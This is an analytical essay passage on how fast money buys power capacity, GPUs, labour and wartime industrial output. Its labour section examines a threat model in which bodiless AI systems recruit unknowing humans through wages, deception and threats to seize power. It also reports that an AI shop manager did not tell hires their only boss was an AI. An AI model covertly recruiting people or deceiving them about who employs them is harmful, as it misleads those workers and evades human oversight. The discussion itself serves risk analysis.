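Several things confound these estimates, most importantly the short time owners had to respond. PJM normally holds each auction more than three years ahead, but delays had cut the notice to between 10 and 23 months. A large gas plant ordered after the first high price, in July 2024, could not have opened by June 2028 without an unusually early place in the turbine queue. Even a plant that was ready to build might have been waiting for a grid connection. So the auctions mostly measure what owners could do with existing plants. For example, PJM (2025) reported that owners had withdrawn plans to retire 17 generating units,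 which total about 1,100 megawatts.

PJM also changed its rules to credit many plants with less capacity than before, and Dominion, the big Virginia utility, rejoined the auction in 2025/26. The calculation uses total installed capacity because neither change affects it. The amount PJM buys is a much less reliable measure of supply. Between the last two auctions it rose 2.8 percent while the price fell 2.5 percent, which gives an elasticity of about −1, but most of that increase came from more generous accreditation and from plants that had not taken part in the previous auction.

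The shortage depends partly on how PJM calculates the reserve margin it needs. Its target rose from 14.7 to 20 percent over the five auctions, and the 14.7 percent it secured for 2028/29 would have met the old target exactly. SemiAnalysis analysts spent six months rebuilding the model behind the target, and their *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells access to its own version of the model, so it has an interest in finding fault with PJM's. If the estimate is right, the high prices partly reflect a mistake, and developers had good reason not to count on them lasting.

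Electricity supply can respond much more strongly to price when developers have more time. In the five auctions for 2015/16 to 2019/20, PJM attracted an average of 5,200 megawatts of new and upgraded capacity at an average price of $116. The latest four auctions averaged 1,200 megawatts at $314. The earlier developers had three years' notice, and shale gas had made it profitable to build gas plants and sell their electricity, so the capacity price was only part of the reason to build. The earlier figures also use PJM's older, more generous accreditation.

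Erik Johnson's 2011 working paper *The Price Elasticity of Supply of Renewable Electricity Generation* estimates a long-run elasticity of 2.7, based on state renewable energy mandates. That is about 200 times the short-run figure from PJM. The two aren't directly comparable, because Johnson studied only renewable electricity, before grid connections became so slow. But the difference is far too large to come from the choice of technology alone, and the time allowed for construction probably explains much of it.

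### GPU supply over six weeks and several years

The rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip rose 114 percent in six weeks of spring 2026. The world's stock of AI computing power was growing about threefold a year, or 13 percent in six weeks. Dividing the log change in supply by the log change in price gives an elasticity of 0.17.

Even that is too high. Chips take so long to make and install that the machines that arrived in April had been ordered in 2025 or earlier, and they would have arrived even if the rent had not risen. The price rise itself added almost no supply within those six weeks.

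The best time to measure supply elasticity is when demand suddenly rises, because this raises the price without directly changing what suppliers can produce. Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 had come just before or during a jump in B200 rents. GPT-5.5, for example, could work with longer documents and needed the B200's larger memory. But he notes that releases and rent increases don't match perfectly, and that supply also affects rents. In November 2025, the arrival of many new B200s cut the chip's premium over the H200 to 28 cents an hour.

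Higher rents may have reduced the supply available to newcomers for a while. AI labs that expected a shortage renewed leases on their old H100s, which kept those machines off the market. Some customers signed contracts through 2028. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies also rushed to secure hardware before it got more expensive, which made the shortage worse. Buyers had little reason to cut back. If an AI tool returns five to ten times what it costs, as SemiAnalysis suggests, its users can afford a much higher rent.

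Production has grown a lot over several years. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 28-fold, from $3.8 billion in the quarter ending in October 2022 to $107.6 billion four years later. The same method can't turn this growth into an elasticity, because better chips made each unit of computing power cheaper over the period, so the formula would give a negative number. The growth was not a response to a higher price, because technology lowered the cost of supply.

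Advanced packaging, the step that joins a GPU to its memory, is a better test because a factory's packaging capacity doesn't grow just because chip designs improve. TSMC roughly doubled this capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, so it grew about fourfold. If the price of packaging rose 50 percent over those two years, which is probably an overestimate, the elasticity would be ln 4 / ln 1.5, or about 3.4. A smaller price rise would make it higher.

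This is a rough figure for one stage of production. TSMC also expanded because Nvidia and other customers had told it how much they would buy, so a higher price without such commitments might have achieved much less. Even if one stage quadruples, the output of finished GPUs will grow by less than that if memory or wafers run short.

### Why manufacturers may decline to expand

US factory capacity for electrical equipment reportedly fell 9 percent after 2019 while prices rose 69 percent. Taken literally, those figures give a supply elasticity of about −0.2, which would mean that higher prices reduced capacity.

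The price increase is believable, at least for transformers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index for them rose by well over half between 2019 and 2024, and Wood Mackenzie has estimated a 77 percent rise for large power transformers by 2025. Not all of the increase was profit for manufacturers, because copper and electrical steel also became more expensive. General inflation was about 26 percent between 2019 and 2025, so a 69 percent price increase over that period would be about 34 percent after inflation.

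The fall in capacity is unconfirmed and harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve's capacity index for electrical equipment also covers household appliances, lighting and batteries, so it could fall because a refrigerator factory closed, even while transformer makers were expanding. A 9 percent drop in the index would therefore be weak evidence that the companies supplying data centers had refused to expand.

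Still, companies can have good reasons to refuse to expand. A factory is hard to sell if demand disappears, and orders for large gas turbines collapsed in the late 2010s. Siemens announced about 6,900 job cuts in 2017, mostly in its power business, and General Electric wrote off $22 billion on its power business the following year.

A company can gain by waiting to build a factory even when building now looks profitable. Suppose a factory costs $500 million and will earn $900 million in today's money if the boom lasts, or $200 million if it doesn't. With even odds, building now has an expected profit of $50 million. If the company waits a year to see whether the boom lasts, it loses $100 million of the earnings from a boom but can avoid building for a bust. It then has a 50 percent chance of making $300 million, which is worth about $136 million today at 10 percent interest. The company should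 therefore wait, even though its customers want the factory now.

A manufacturer with few competitors has another reason to be cautious about expanding, because its own expansion can lower the price of everything it sells. Suppose it makes 100 transformers a year for $6 million each and sells them for $10 million. If making ten more would push the price down to $9.5 million, it would earn $35 million on the extra ten but $50 million less on the first hundred. Manufacturers can each hold back for this reason without any agreement among them. A new competitor could still profit from entering the market, but it would need trained workers, test equipment and customers who trust it.

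Power plant developers face a similar problem in PJM, where an auction sets the capacity price for only one year. At the price cap, a gas plant receives about $94,000 a year per megawatt of installed capacity. A large gas plant costs $2,000–2,500 per kilowatt, and repaying that over 20 years at 10 percent interest takes $235,000–294,000 per megawatt each year. Capacity payments at the cap would cover only a third to two-fifths of that, and the plant would have to earn the rest by selling electricity. The developer also can't be sure of receiving those payments for more than a year. Without the cap, the July price would have covered roughly 55 to 70 percent of the annual repayment.

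Buyers can reduce this risk by signing longer contracts. In June 2026, PJM began matching large electricity users with developers for contracts that often last ten years or more. It also plans to start buying emergency generation on March 1, 2027, and to charge the cost to the large users responsible for the shortage (PJM, 2026).

Some equipment makers are expanding. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia, which it expects to open in 2028. By then transformer prices will have been high for more than five years.

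## How readily does money buy human labor for physical work?

A person or an AI agent can already hire someone for a simple errand in minutes or hours. Filling an ordinary job takes about a month. Data centers need electricians, who train for four or five years, so a developer in a hurry mostly has to hire them away from other projects.

### The argument that an AI could hire hands

The Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* responds to a common objection to worries about AI, that software has no body. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilization and can reach Earth only through the internet. He argues that if this would be worrying, so is a similar number of AI systems without bodies.

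Such AI systems could earn money and recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them. The property would officially belong to humans, so the authorities might not realize what it was for. Some helpers would be knowing allies, while others would not know whom they were helping. Karnofsky adds in a footnote that an AI could also sign a contract digitally and send the payment itself.

As a claim about paid labor, this rests on three premises:

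- People will work for an employer they never meet.
- They will do so without knowing what the work is for.
- The employer can split a large project into tasks that strangers can do separately.

The AI systems Karnofsky describes recruit people through wages, deception, threats and promises. Paying people is the simplest of these methods and the easiest to check against existing markets.

### Waiting times and wages

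The pay figures below are US medians for May 2024 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, except for New York's legal minimum for delivery workers. The waiting times for errands, temporary staff and groups of electricians are approximate.

| Type of work | Usual wait | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| App-based errands | Minutes to hours | At least $21.44 for deliveries in New York City (2025) |
| Temporary staff | One day to a week | About $18 for hand laborers, plus the agency's fee |
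| Ordinary hiring | 3–6 weeks | About $24 across all occupations |
| A group of licensed electricians | Weeks to months | About $30 |
| A newly trained electrician | 4–5 years | About half the full rate at first |

The economists Steven Davis, Jason Faberman and John Haltiwanger used a government survey of employers to estimate how long ordinary jobs take to fill. In the early 2000s, US employers filled about 5 percent of their openings each working day, so the average opening lasted 1/0.05, or 20 working days. A later index using the same method reached about 30 working days in 2018. Construction openings filled much faster, in about 8 days, probably because contractors often rehire people they know or call a union hall that keeps a list of available members.

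A temporary staffing agency is faster still because it already has workers signed up. It is also their legal employer and handles their payroll. Agencies commonly add 40 to 60 percent to the wage, so an $18 laborer costs the client $25–29 an hour. At $27 an hour, a million dollars pays for about 900 laborers for a week, or 18 for a year. An hour of labor costs as much as ten hours on an H100.

AI can speed up screening and scheduling, but it doesn't increase the number of people who want a job. Fortune reported in June 2026 that the restaurant chain Chipotle had used an AI bot to cut its hiring time from 12 days to 4.

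### A marketplace for AI agents that need people

RentAHuman is a website that opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire humans. An agent connects to it through a software interface, posts a task and a price, and chooses among the applicants. The site holds the payment until the buyer approves proof of the work. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

Finding applicants has been easy. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings about two weeks after the launch. The median pay was $25 per worker and the median listing had 29 applications, but buyers had filled few of the openings. About a third of the listings came through software channels, though a person may have been directing the software. One agent requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, and another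 offered $90 for the design of a robot body.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine task listings on May 31, nearly all on RentAHuman. Two rival sites had one listing between them. Of the 779, 48.5 percent asked for physical action. Only 72 carried a label identifying the buyer as an agent or bot. These came from 20 account names, and nobody had verified the labels. Buyers had already canceled 404 of the 779 listings, though this doesn't mean the work had failed.

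On these figures, the site had about a thousand profiles for every task, so it was short of paying customers. One journalist looked for work there and earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). Futurism's *Liberation Day* describes a bot that hired a man for $270 to return a lobster to the sea. He did it and filmed the result, then complained that he had worked for two days without pay. The bot's human handlers said they had sent the money. They had also helped the bot, so the case is weak evidence of what an agent can arrange alone.

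The market gives more support to the second premise. Workers see the task but not its purpose, and often can't tell what kind of buyer they are dealing with. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 300 of the 303 listings labeled the buyer as human, including every listing posted through a software channel.

### AI managers in San Francisco and Stockholm

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, has tried longer-term employment. Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that the company took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time workers.

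Luna made some odd mistakes as an employer. In interviews, it did not tell the two workers that their only boss would be an AI, according to SFist (2026). It also scheduled no one for opening day, though it persuaded one of them to come in at the last minute. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through a website's country menu.

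Later, one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs' staff told it to look up its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

Another Andon agent, Mona, opened a café in Stockholm. It applied for permits, advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed applicants by phone and hired baristas, according to Euronews (2026). The café later passed a Swedish labor inspection (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). It took in more than $5,700 in its first few weeks, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

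Both agents found staff without much trouble but were weaker at managing them. This weakness may not last, because Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and developers have since released stronger models.

The legal arrangements will probably change more slowly. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't legally employ anyone. In the United States, a business that applies for an employer tax number has to name a responsible human, and it must check that each new employee is allowed to work in the country. Luna said it had signed the shop's lease, but the law required a human to sign it.

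An agent can avoid some of this by paying contractors for single tasks. It still needs an account and a means of payment, and it needs a company with people behind it to hire permanent staff.

### Strangers who took money for sabotage

People will work for an employer they never meet, and some of the best evidence for this comes from crime. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has paid people across Europe to carry out arson, vandalism and other attacks. The Associated Press has counted more than 150 incidents that Western officials link to Moscow, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Russia recruited many of these people online, and some did not know whom they were working for.

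Money, more than ideology, attracts people to carry out sabotage for Russia in Europe, according to Euractiv's *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026). Notes from Poland (2026) reports that about 95 percent of the perpetrators in one international study were civilians with no formal ties to Russian intelligence. *Russia's low-level agents*, an academic study of 145 perpetrators, found that most were men in their mid-thirties. If people will risk years in prison for a stranger's money, an employer offering legal errands should easily find workers.

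The recruits' success rate is much harder to estimate, because researchers can list only people whom the police or journalists have identified. Such a list probably omits recruits who took the money and did nothing, as well as those who were never noticed. Its arrest rate would therefore overstate the risk of arrest, and the absence of those who did nothing would make recruits look more reliable than they are.

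A London case shows what can go wrong. In March 2024, several men set fire to a warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Police arrested the organizer within about three weeks, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. His handler had refused to pay for the fire and complained that he had acted without approval.

Russia can tolerate many failures. Kinga Redlowska, who studies illicit finance, explains in The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks create fear and use up security resources. But Poland's security service says Russia is moving from individual recruits to professional networks. The loss of competence and secrecy described in Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* suggests that amateurs may have proved too unreliable. Better policing could also explain the change.

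These cases support the first two premises much more than the third. Damaging a building takes far less skill and coordination than constructing one, and a half-finished data center is useless to its owner.

### Can strangers do a large project in pieces?

Suppose a project consists of 100 necessary tasks, and each hired worker has a 95 percent chance of doing a task properly. If the chances are independent, the project succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If the employer notices every failure and hires a second worker to try again, each task fails only 0.25 percent of the time, and the project's chance of success rises to 78 percent.

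Checking the work therefore matters more than finding workers. This may be why 37 percent of RentAHuman listings asked for photographs as evidence and 27 percent asked for video. A photograph can prove that a parcel reached a door, but not that an electrician tightened every connection inside a switchboard, so somebody competent has to test the switchboard on site.

The employer also has to keep track of everything. Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune journalists send requests to a purchasing agent, Vendo. According to Lichtenberg, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made and then rushed to buy everything the night before an event, and the goods arrived just in time. A more capable agent could probably coordinate hundreds of workers better than a human manager, because it can read every message and never sleeps. But some mistakes, such as badly poured concrete, are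 expensive to redo even if the agent notices them immediately.

### The shortage of electricians

The United States had about 819,000 electricians in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expects roughly 81,000 openings a year over the following decade. Many states require about 8,000 hours of supervised work before they issue a license. Higher pay can attract apprentices in December 2026, but most of them won't qualify until about 2031. Until then, employers can get more work out of existing electricians through overtime, travel and later retirement. They can also train people for a single task instead of a whole trade, as wartime shipyards did, but licensed electricians still have to supervise the work.

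In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 92 percent of construction firms that were hiring reported difficulty filling positions, and 45 percent said labor shortages had delayed projects. OpenAI told the White House the same year that its plans would need about 20 percent of the country's existing skilled tradespeople over five years. Both organizations were asking the government to support training, so they had a reason to emphasize the shortage.

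A rough calculation gives a smaller national figure. About 6,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, at its busiest, or 5,000 per gigawatt. At that ratio, building 16 gigawatts at once would take 80,000 people. If 40 percent were electricians, that would be 32,000, or 4 percent of all US electricians. This leaves out the workers who build power plants, transmission lines and equipment factories. Even so, it suggests that the shortage is mainly of workers in the right places with the right experience. Abilene has only about 130,000 residents, so many of the campus's workers had to come from elsewhere.

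A single developer can readily attract workers by paying more. Suppose the 100-megawatt data center needs 400 electricians for 18 months, or 3,000 hours each. At $100 an hour, including benefits and the contractor's costs, they would cost $120 million. Doubling that rate would add $120 million, which the site could earn back in five weeks if it rented out its GPUs at $3 an hour each. A school or hospital can't easily match that offer. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that workers who moved to data center construction often earned 25 to 30 percent more than before.

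But most of these electricians come from other projects, just as a newcomer's GPUs mostly come from other customers when supply is fixed. If all data center developers doubled wages, they would still be competing for much the same people. Some companies are therefore paying for training. In 2025 Google agreed to fund a program to train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices, though many of the apprentices won't qualify until around 2030.

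### What workers don't bring with them

During its first week of stocking the Stockholm café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had willing workers and plenty of ingredients but no stove. When the staff pointed out the missing stove, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026).

Missing equipment costs far more on a construction site. If the 400 electricians arrive before the transformer does, keeping them there costs $1.6 million a week. Hiring more people speeds up a project only while a labor shortage is delaying it. Electricians can't manufacture a transformer, issue an air permit or approve a grid connection.

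A buyer can also pay someone to organize the work. Developers usually hire a general contractor, which brings supervisors, insurance, licenses and subcontractors who have worked together before. An AI agent with enough money could do the same and wouldn't have to manage the workers itself. But the contractor will want to know who owns the land, who holds the permits and whether the client can pay for the whole building, so the agent faces the same checks as any other unknown buyer.

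Here, one of Karnofsky's knowing allies would be more useful than a thousand people hired through an app. Someone who already runs a construction company has its credit history, its suppliers and the trust of local officials. They also have much more to lose than someone paid $25 to deliver a parcel, and more reason to ask what the building is for.

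## How fast did industrial capacity expand in wartime?

US factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. The federal government paid for new plants, decided whose orders suppliers filled first and banned some competing products. These powers let it remove obstacles that money alone can't remove. Even so, the largest new bomber plant took three years to reach full output, and the country nearly ran out of rubber.

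### What the United States built

In May 1940, days after Germany invaded France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) reports that the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets thought this was more than the country could produce. In 1944 alone, factories built almost twice that many.

But U.S. war production increased slowly at first. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the country had built only 1 in 12 of its wartime aircraft and spent barely 5 percent of its wartime defense total.

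The aircraft and shipping figures below are rounded. Deadweight tons measure how much a ship can carry. The rubber figures come from PSLC, a polymer education site, and cover GR-S, the main synthetic substitute for natural rubber in tires.

| Year | Military aircraft | Merchant ships (million deadweight tons) | GR-S rubber (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | 0.6 | Negligible |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 1.1 | Negligible |
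| 1942 | 47,800 | 8.1 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 19.2 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 16.3 | 670,268 |

Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant, near Detroit, in April 1941. The first complete B-24 came off the line 17 months later, and Ford had built only 56 by the end of 1942. The plant did not reach its planned rate of about one bomber an hour until the spring of 1944. Ford understood mass production, but it had to train tens of thousands of people who had never built an aircraft, and the Army kept changing the design. The Army eventually agreed to buy standard planes and modify them elsewhere.

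The Liberty ship was a simple cargo vessel that shipyards welded together from large prefabricated sections. The first took 244 days from the start of construction to delivery in December 1941. By 1943 the average was about six weeks, and the yards delivered more than 1,200 ships that year.

### The rubber shortage

Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off 97 percent of the US supply of natural rubber. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, puts much of the blame for the government's slow preparation on Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending. In February 1941 Jones canceled a plan for synthetic rubber plants because he didn't want to waste public money. He also held back on buying natural rubber, partly because he feared that aggressive bidding would push up the price.

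After Pearl Harbor, money was no longer a problem, and the government built 51 plants for making synthetic rubber and its ingredients, at a cost of about $700 million. The first plant for butadiene, a gas needed to make the rubber, opened only in April 1943, and the three largest plants making it from petroleum didn't start until 1944, according to Conversable Economist's *When rubber was the critical imported good* (2026). Plants that made butadiene from alcohol opened sooner and produced more than their rated capacity. Synthetic rubber output approached the country's prewar rubber consumption about two and a half years after the attack, but most products still needed some natural rubber mixed in. At the end of 1944 the US had 93,650 long tons of natural rubber left, about six weeks' use at the 1941 rate.

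Field estimates that buying and storing enough extra natural rubber before the war to replace all the synthetic would have cost $780 million. Building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost nearly $2.2 billion. He assumes that such a large purchase would not have raised the price above 20 cents a pound, which seems optimistic, but the stockpile would still have been cheaper even if the price had tripled. Buyers could get the rubber in 1940, but by the spring of 1942 they could not get it out of Singapore at any price.

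### Where the extra output came from

Employers began with idle workers and machines. About one in seven workers was unemployed in 1940 by the usual measure, so factories could hire without taking people from each other. By late 1941 the economy was close to full employment, but most of the weapons had yet to be built. Employers then recruited more women, teenagers and older people, and lengthened the working week.

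Converted factories were the next source of capacity. The government stopped production of civilian cars in February 1942, and carmakers switched to tanks, trucks, guns and aircraft engines. They already had buildings, managers, suppliers and skilled workers. Many of their general-purpose machines could cut parts for tanks as well as cars, though carmakers had to store or scrap more specialized machines.

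The government also paid for many of the new factories the country needed. By Field's estimate, government-owned plant and equipment added about 8 percent to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944. Private companies usually ran these plants, and they didn't have to borrow for a factory that might have no customers after the war. Transformer and turbine manufacturers are cautious today because they face the same risk of building factories and then losing the demand for them.

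In Ilzetzki's data on aircraft production, hours worked and factory floor space both grew about 2.5-fold after January 1942, while the number of planes produced grew 3.5-fold. More labor and space therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the growth (ln 2.5 / ln 3.5), and higher productivity for the rest. Measuring output by weight, to allow for bigger planes, raises productivity's share to more than half. Both estimates probably overstate productivity's share slightly, because workers in January 1942 were spending many of their hours on planes they would finish months later.

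### Why priority ratings failed

At first, the government tried to direct materials by rating orders. Suppliers had to fill orders rated A-1 before those rated A-2, and so on. But officials could issue a high rating without checking whether there was enough metal to fill the order, so every agency sought top ratings for its own projects. By 1942 so many orders carried the top rating that officials created new ones above it, and soon too many orders carried those as well.

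Suppose mills can supply 100 tons of copper, but the Army has top-rated orders for 90 tons and the Navy for 60. Both have the same rating, so officials can't use it to decide who should go without. If each gets two-thirds of its order, some tanks may lack wiring and some ships may lack pumps, and the steel already in them sits unused. During the summer and fall of 1942, scores of production lines stopped briefly because materials had run out.

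The government announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942. It covered steel, copper and aluminum, which almost every weapon needed, and worked like a set of bank accounts:

1. Manufacturers listed how much of each metal they needed for each product, and when.
2. Agencies such as the War Department and the Navy added up these lists and sent them to the War Production Board, which ran the industrial war effort.
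3. The board compared the total with expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount for the quarter.
4. Each agency cut its program to fit, then divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their suppliers.

In the example, the board might give the Army 60 tons and the Navy 40. The Army would have to plan fewer tanks and the Navy fewer ships, but they could finish the ones they started.

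The plan began partial operation on April 1, 1943, and full operation on July 1, with fourteen agencies receiving allotments, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated methods distribution materials and fabricated parts* (1943). The plan can't explain the earlier surge, because aircraft output had already more than doubled in 1942 under the flawed ratings. Field dates the peak of economic mobilization to November 1943, only four months after the plan was fully running. Its main contribution was probably to keep shortages from stopping production at that peak.

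### How much did manufacturers learn?

People usually get faster at a task they repeat. Economists describe this with a learning curve, in which the hours needed for the *n*th unit are

*h*ₙ = *h*₁ × *n*^(−*b*).

If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the hours per unit by 20 percent. A yard that spends a million hours on its first ship would spend 800,000 on its second, 640,000 on its fourth and 512,000 on its eighth.

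Liberty ships became a textbook example of learning by doing because many yards built the same design repeatedly. But the yards were also adding cranes and welding equipment, which earlier studies had largely ignored. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records from the National Archives to measure this investment and the quality of the ships. Accounting for the new equipment cut the estimated effect of learning by around half. Some of the remaining gain came from lower quality, as hulls cracked and a few ships broke in two.

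Another problem with learning curves is that the government gave more orders to factories it expected to do well. Productive factories therefore gained more experience, so experience would appear to raise productivity even if it taught them nothing. Ilzetzki addresses this using monthly records from 61 aircraft plants, which made 83 models. To isolate changes in demand, he predicts each production line's orders from other plants' output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers or fighters. The military chose between these types mainly for strategic reasons, so shifts in demand shouldn't depend on how efficient any one plant was.

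Ilzetzki finds that when demand for the planes made on a production line rose 1 percent, the line's productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) rose by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were already running close to capacity. Those plants were more likely to replace nearly handmade construction with standardized production lines, and they sent more work to subcontractors. He calls this "learning by necessity". His results are good evidence that a factory under pressure can get more from its existing machines and staff, and that advance estimates of its capacity may be too low.

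In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023), Field argues that productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell. He puts the drop at 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, and at 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, or nearly a fifth over those four years. He attributes this to companies suddenly having to make unfamiliar products, and to shortages that interrupted production and led companies to hoard materials.

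Both economists could be right. Suppose a factory spends 40,000 labor hours on its first B-24 and eventually cuts that to 20,000. It then switches to the larger B-29, which takes 120,000 hours at first and 60,000 later. Productivity has doubled on each production line. But if a B-29 is worth only two B-24s, the factory now needs 30,000 hours for the equivalent of one B-24, so it is a third less productive than just before the switch. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, the factory is as productive as it was just before the switch.

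No market set a price for either bomber, so nobody really knows which is correct. Field deflates the value of output with consumer prices, which is questionable for a year such as 1944, when munitions were about 40 percent of manufacturing. He considers his comparison of 1941 with 1948 more reliable because both were peacetime years. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. Ilzetzki's results can't settle the dispute, because he compares production lines in the same month, which removes the effects of anything that affected all of them, including shortages.

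The disagreement matters less for the speed of expansion than it might seem. If Field is right, the country built its weapons mostly by using far more labor and capital, and any similar expansion would require buying those inputs.

### Artillery shells since 2022

The US Army has had plenty of money for 155-millimeter shells, the standard heavy artillery ammunition of NATO armies, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It planned to increase monthly production from 14,000 to 100,000 by October 2025. Production had reached 36,000 a month by March 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). The article gives the Pentagon inspector general's figures for each plant that makes the shells' metal bodies.

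| Plant | Monthly goal | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

The artillery shell plant in Mesquite cost the Army $469 million and opened in May 2024. To save time, its operator, General Dynamics, bought equipment designed for an older shell and tried to adapt it to the current one, which is slightly longer and heavier. Army officials accepted the risk because the machines were already available. Nearly two years after opening, the plant had not produced one usable shell body. General Dynamics will now reportedly spend $200 million of its own money and replace the equipment (Altman, 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*).

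The Army is expanding the factories that fill shells with explosive, and expects them to handle 140,000 a month by December 2027, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). The added capacity won't help without enough shell bodies to fill. The three older plants will make 71,000 bodies a month if they meet their goals. The Army hopes for another 20,000 from Mesquite and 9,000 from new suppliers by December 2028, so even if everything goes to plan, it will reach 100,000 a month more than three years late.

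The Pentagon also worries that the government's only plant for howitzer barrels can't keep up with demand (Peck, 2026, *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon has no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to what the military needs (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). The Controlled Materials Plan forced agencies to make that link for metals in 1943.

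### Why Ukraine could multiply its drone output

Ukrainian officials report that the country made a few thousand drones in 2022, around 300,000 in 2023 and 2.2 million in 2024. They have reason to publicize high totals, but even half that growth would be far faster than the growth in the Army's shell production.

The difference in industrial effort is smaller than the difference in unit counts. Most of these drones are small, and many cost about $500. At that price, 2.2 million would cost roughly $1.1 billion. At $3,000 each, 36,000 shells a month cost about $1.3 billion a year.

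Still, small drones are much easier to scale up than shells. A workshop can assemble them by hand from motors, batteries and circuit boards that factories, mostly in China, already make in huge quantities for consumers. Ukraine only had to add assembly, which hundreds of companies could do at once. If one failed, the others carried on, whereas Mesquite alone was supposed to supply 30 percent of the Army's shells. A new drone design can also reach the front within weeks. An army can tolerate a drone that crashes, but a faulty shell may explode inside the gun, so the Army can't simply relax its specifications for shells.

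The drawback of this speed is dependence on China, which has restricted exports of some drone parts. Judson (2025) reports in *Army’s big drone ambition runs into the hard part* that the US Army is trying to copy the approach at home by making drones at depots and arsenals that once made tank parts and shells.

### What a government could do about chips and power

A government that treated AI computing power as it treated bombers in 1942 could remove many of the obstacles that private buyers face. The Defense Production Act already lets the US president require suppliers to fill certain orders before those of other customers. Some of the other powers listed here would need new laws.

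| Obstacle | What the US government could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Other tenants on existing GPUs | Take over the machines and compensate the owners | Moving data and software, days to weeks |
| Zoning and air permits | Override them | Construction, 12–18 months |
| Grid studies and queues | Connect data centers first and ration other users | Substations, 2–3 years |
| Weak credit | Pay for the site or guarantee the loans | Very little |
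| Electricians working elsewhere | Move them to priority projects | Training new ones, 4–5 years |
| A place in the queue for new chips | Redirect chips sold by US companies | Making more, at least 8 months |

The quickest gains would come from taking computing power and electricity from other users, much as the government stopped car production to free factories for tanks. In the United States, seizing the hyperscalers' GPUs would give one project millions of chips within weeks, but it wouldn't increase the number of chips in the world.

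Chipmakers could also convert some production. TSMC's most advanced lines make phone processors as well as AI chips, and memory makers can shift wafers from ordinary memory to the kind GPUs need. If governments ordered these companies to stop supplying phone and computer makers, consumers would have to go without new phones, but more GPUs might start arriving in eight to ten months, provided TSMC had enough packaging capacity.

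A chip factory is also much harder to create than a wartime bomber plant. Carmakers could use their existing buildings and lathes to make tanks, but advanced chips need extremely clean rooms and machines that only a few companies can build. A small error in any of more than a thousand steps can ruin a chip. Engineers also learn from mistakes more slowly. If a wafer takes four months to process and a fault shows up only in the finished chip, they can test only three successive corrections a year. They speed this up by inspecting wafers during processing and running many experiments in parallel, but shipbuilders who launched a vessel every few days could see their mistakes much sooner.

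Willow Run also gives little reason to expect wartime powers to make factory construction much faster. Ford took three years to reach full output there with the government's full support. In peacetime, TSMC took three and a half years to begin volume production at its first Arizona factory, although it still had to increase output after that.

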